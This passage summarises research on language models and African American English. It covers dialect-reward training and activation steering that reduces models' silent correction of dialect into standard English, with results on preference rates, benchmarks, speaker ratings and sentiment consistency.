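Painter and colleagues also tried rewarding models directly for dialect. A classifier's estimate of how many dialect features each reply contained made up 80% of the reward, and the rest measured whether the reply kept its meaning. GRPO, the training method that produced the most dialect features, also produced the replies that people found least dialectal in a direct comparison of three methods. This suggests that counting features isn't enough to capture how speakers combine them.

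### Steering a model away from silent correction

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses it to counter models' preference for continuing dialect text in standard English. The researchers gave each model 7,000 tweets in both varieties and calculated the average difference between the internal numbers the two versions produced. This gives a direction in each layer that leads from standard English towards the dialect. They then added it in the four layers that affected the preference most:

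h′ = h + β × w × v

Here h is the list of numbers for a token in one layer, v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's weight, and β sets the overall strength.

On 2,000 new pairs, steering made all six models choose the dialect continuation of a dialect text more often, by 18 to 24 points. Phi-4's rate rose from 39.3% to 58.3%. A LoRA adapter trained on matching continuations raised the rate by only 6 to 12 points. In standard English contexts, the models' choices changed by less than 3 points, and scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed by at most 2.5. The largest side effect was in Phi-3, whose perplexity on standard English rose by 19%.

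Three native speakers also compared continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered model's continuation a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the ordinary model's 9.8% of the time. They flagged 5.1% of the steered model's continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the ordinary model's. The speakers belonged to the research team, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

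None of this measures whether a model answers dialect questions correctly. The sentiment test comes closest. Steering raised the share of tweets that Phi-4 labelled the same way in both varieties from 74% to 86%. Two versions that get the same label are either both right or both wrong, so

drop in worst-case accuracy ≤ share of questions answered differently

For Phi-4, the largest possible drop on this task therefore shrank from 26 points to 14. Steering could still have made some labels consistently wrong, but there was no way to check because the tweets had no reference answers. The steering direction comes from African American English tweets, so developers would need new paired texts to do the same for Singaporean or Indian English.
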